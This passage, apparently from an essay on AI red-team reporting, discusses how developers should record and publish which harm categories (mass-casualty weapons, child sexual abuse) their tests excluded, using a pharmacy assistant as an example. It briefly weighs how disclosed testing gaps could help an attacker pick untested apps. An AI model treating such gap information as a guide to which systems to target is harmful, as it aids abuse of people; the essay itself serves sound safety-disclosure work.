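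The faulty entry may cause damage later. Suppose the supplier replaces the model in January. Under the complete entry, the replacement reopens the decision, and the head of patient safety has to find out whether the supplier has repeated its weapons tests on the new model. Nobody has a reason to ask if the entry is faulty, and by spring the pharmacy's managers may remember only that the assistant passed its red-team test.

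### Exclusions in published documents

Some published statements about limits are much more informative than others. Runway, which makes AI video tools, writes in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it tests its models before release "to the extent legally permissible". Giving a reason is better than giving none, but the phrase alone doesn't specify which country's law applies, how far short of the legal line the testers stopped, or which proxies they used. A company could use the same words whether it had tested hundreds of lawful substitutes or none.

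*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, the 2026 study that removed suspected CSAM requests from its test set, is more exact. It gives the category, the number of requests removed and how the researchers identified them. Readers can see that removing 5 of 880 requests, or about 0.6%, can hardly have changed the overall success rate, and that this rate is no evidence about CSAM. An automatic annotator selected the requests, so a short description of its errors would also be useful.

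Creţu and colleagues' study of image models is best at documenting which claims its results can't support, because the researchers state the limits of their glasses proxy. This makes their headline claim weaker, but it prevents a company from citing the study as a direct test of CSAM.

The EU code requires developers to describe, for each relevant evaluation, the tasks, the scoring and how they tried to bring out the model's full abilities. They must also include reports from outside evaluators where these are available, or justify not having used any. A list of the tests a developer ran doesn't show which ones it decided against, so a separate line for exclusions would be useful in the developer's report.

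Developers must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These let a reader check whether the probes were as severe as the developer claims, but they are much less useful for finding failures. If 2% of probes succeed, five samples have only about a 10% chance of including a success.

### How much to publish

Publishing a cap could help attackers, but only a little. Someone who reads that the pharmacy sent no probes about weapons learns what its testers didn't check. However, he could try such a request himself in a minute, and the assistant may still refuse even though no one tested it on weapons.

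Knowing which apps haven't run a test helps an offender more when each attempt is risky. Suppose he wants to make a fake nude from a colleague's photograph, fifty photo apps might do it, and a failed attempt could get him banned or reported. Forty-five of the apps publish that they have tested this with consenting adults, and five publish that they haven't. He will probably try those five first. But app stores, journalists and customers can read the same statements and put pressure on the five companies. If the five published nothing, he could infer nearly as much from their silence.

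The risk of revealing a limit depends partly on the reason for it. Anyone can look up a legal limit, and most people could guess that a pharmacy doesn't test for missile designs. It is more dangerous to reveal a gap caused by poor containment, such as a part of the pharmacy's live ordering system that it can't yet test safely. Listing the languages or disguises the testers left out would also help an attacker more than naming a category.

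The usual advice is to keep a full internal record and publish a shorter one. Scarfone and colleagues expect reports to vary by audience and treat the test plan itself as sensitive. A sample framework for AI developers from the research organisation METR (2025) has separate headings for record keeping and public documentation. The Technology Coalition wants developers to explain their policies clearly without giving details that offenders could exploit. Under the EU code, the European Commission's AI Office gets the developer's report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions, while the public may see only a summary.

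There is a danger that the public version shrinks until it resembles the faulty entry. To prevent this, the company could allow itself to leave out prompts, methods and exact numbers, but never the existence of an untested range. The pharmacy's public statement might read:

> In September 2026, the pharmacy tested its assistant with requests that could lead to a death, including requests about overdoses, private records and wrong orders. It tested insults and hate only up to the level of limited harm to one person. It did not test requests about mass-casualty weapons or child sexual abuse, so its own results give no direct evidence about them. For these, it relies on its supplier's published tests. The pharmacy will review these limits by March 2027, or sooner if it changes the model.

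The short version shows customers and regulators what the pharmacy left out, and it gives an attacker almost nothing they couldn't have guessed. Customers and regulators still have to trust that it matches the full version. An outside auditor who has read both could confirm that they match without publishing anything more.
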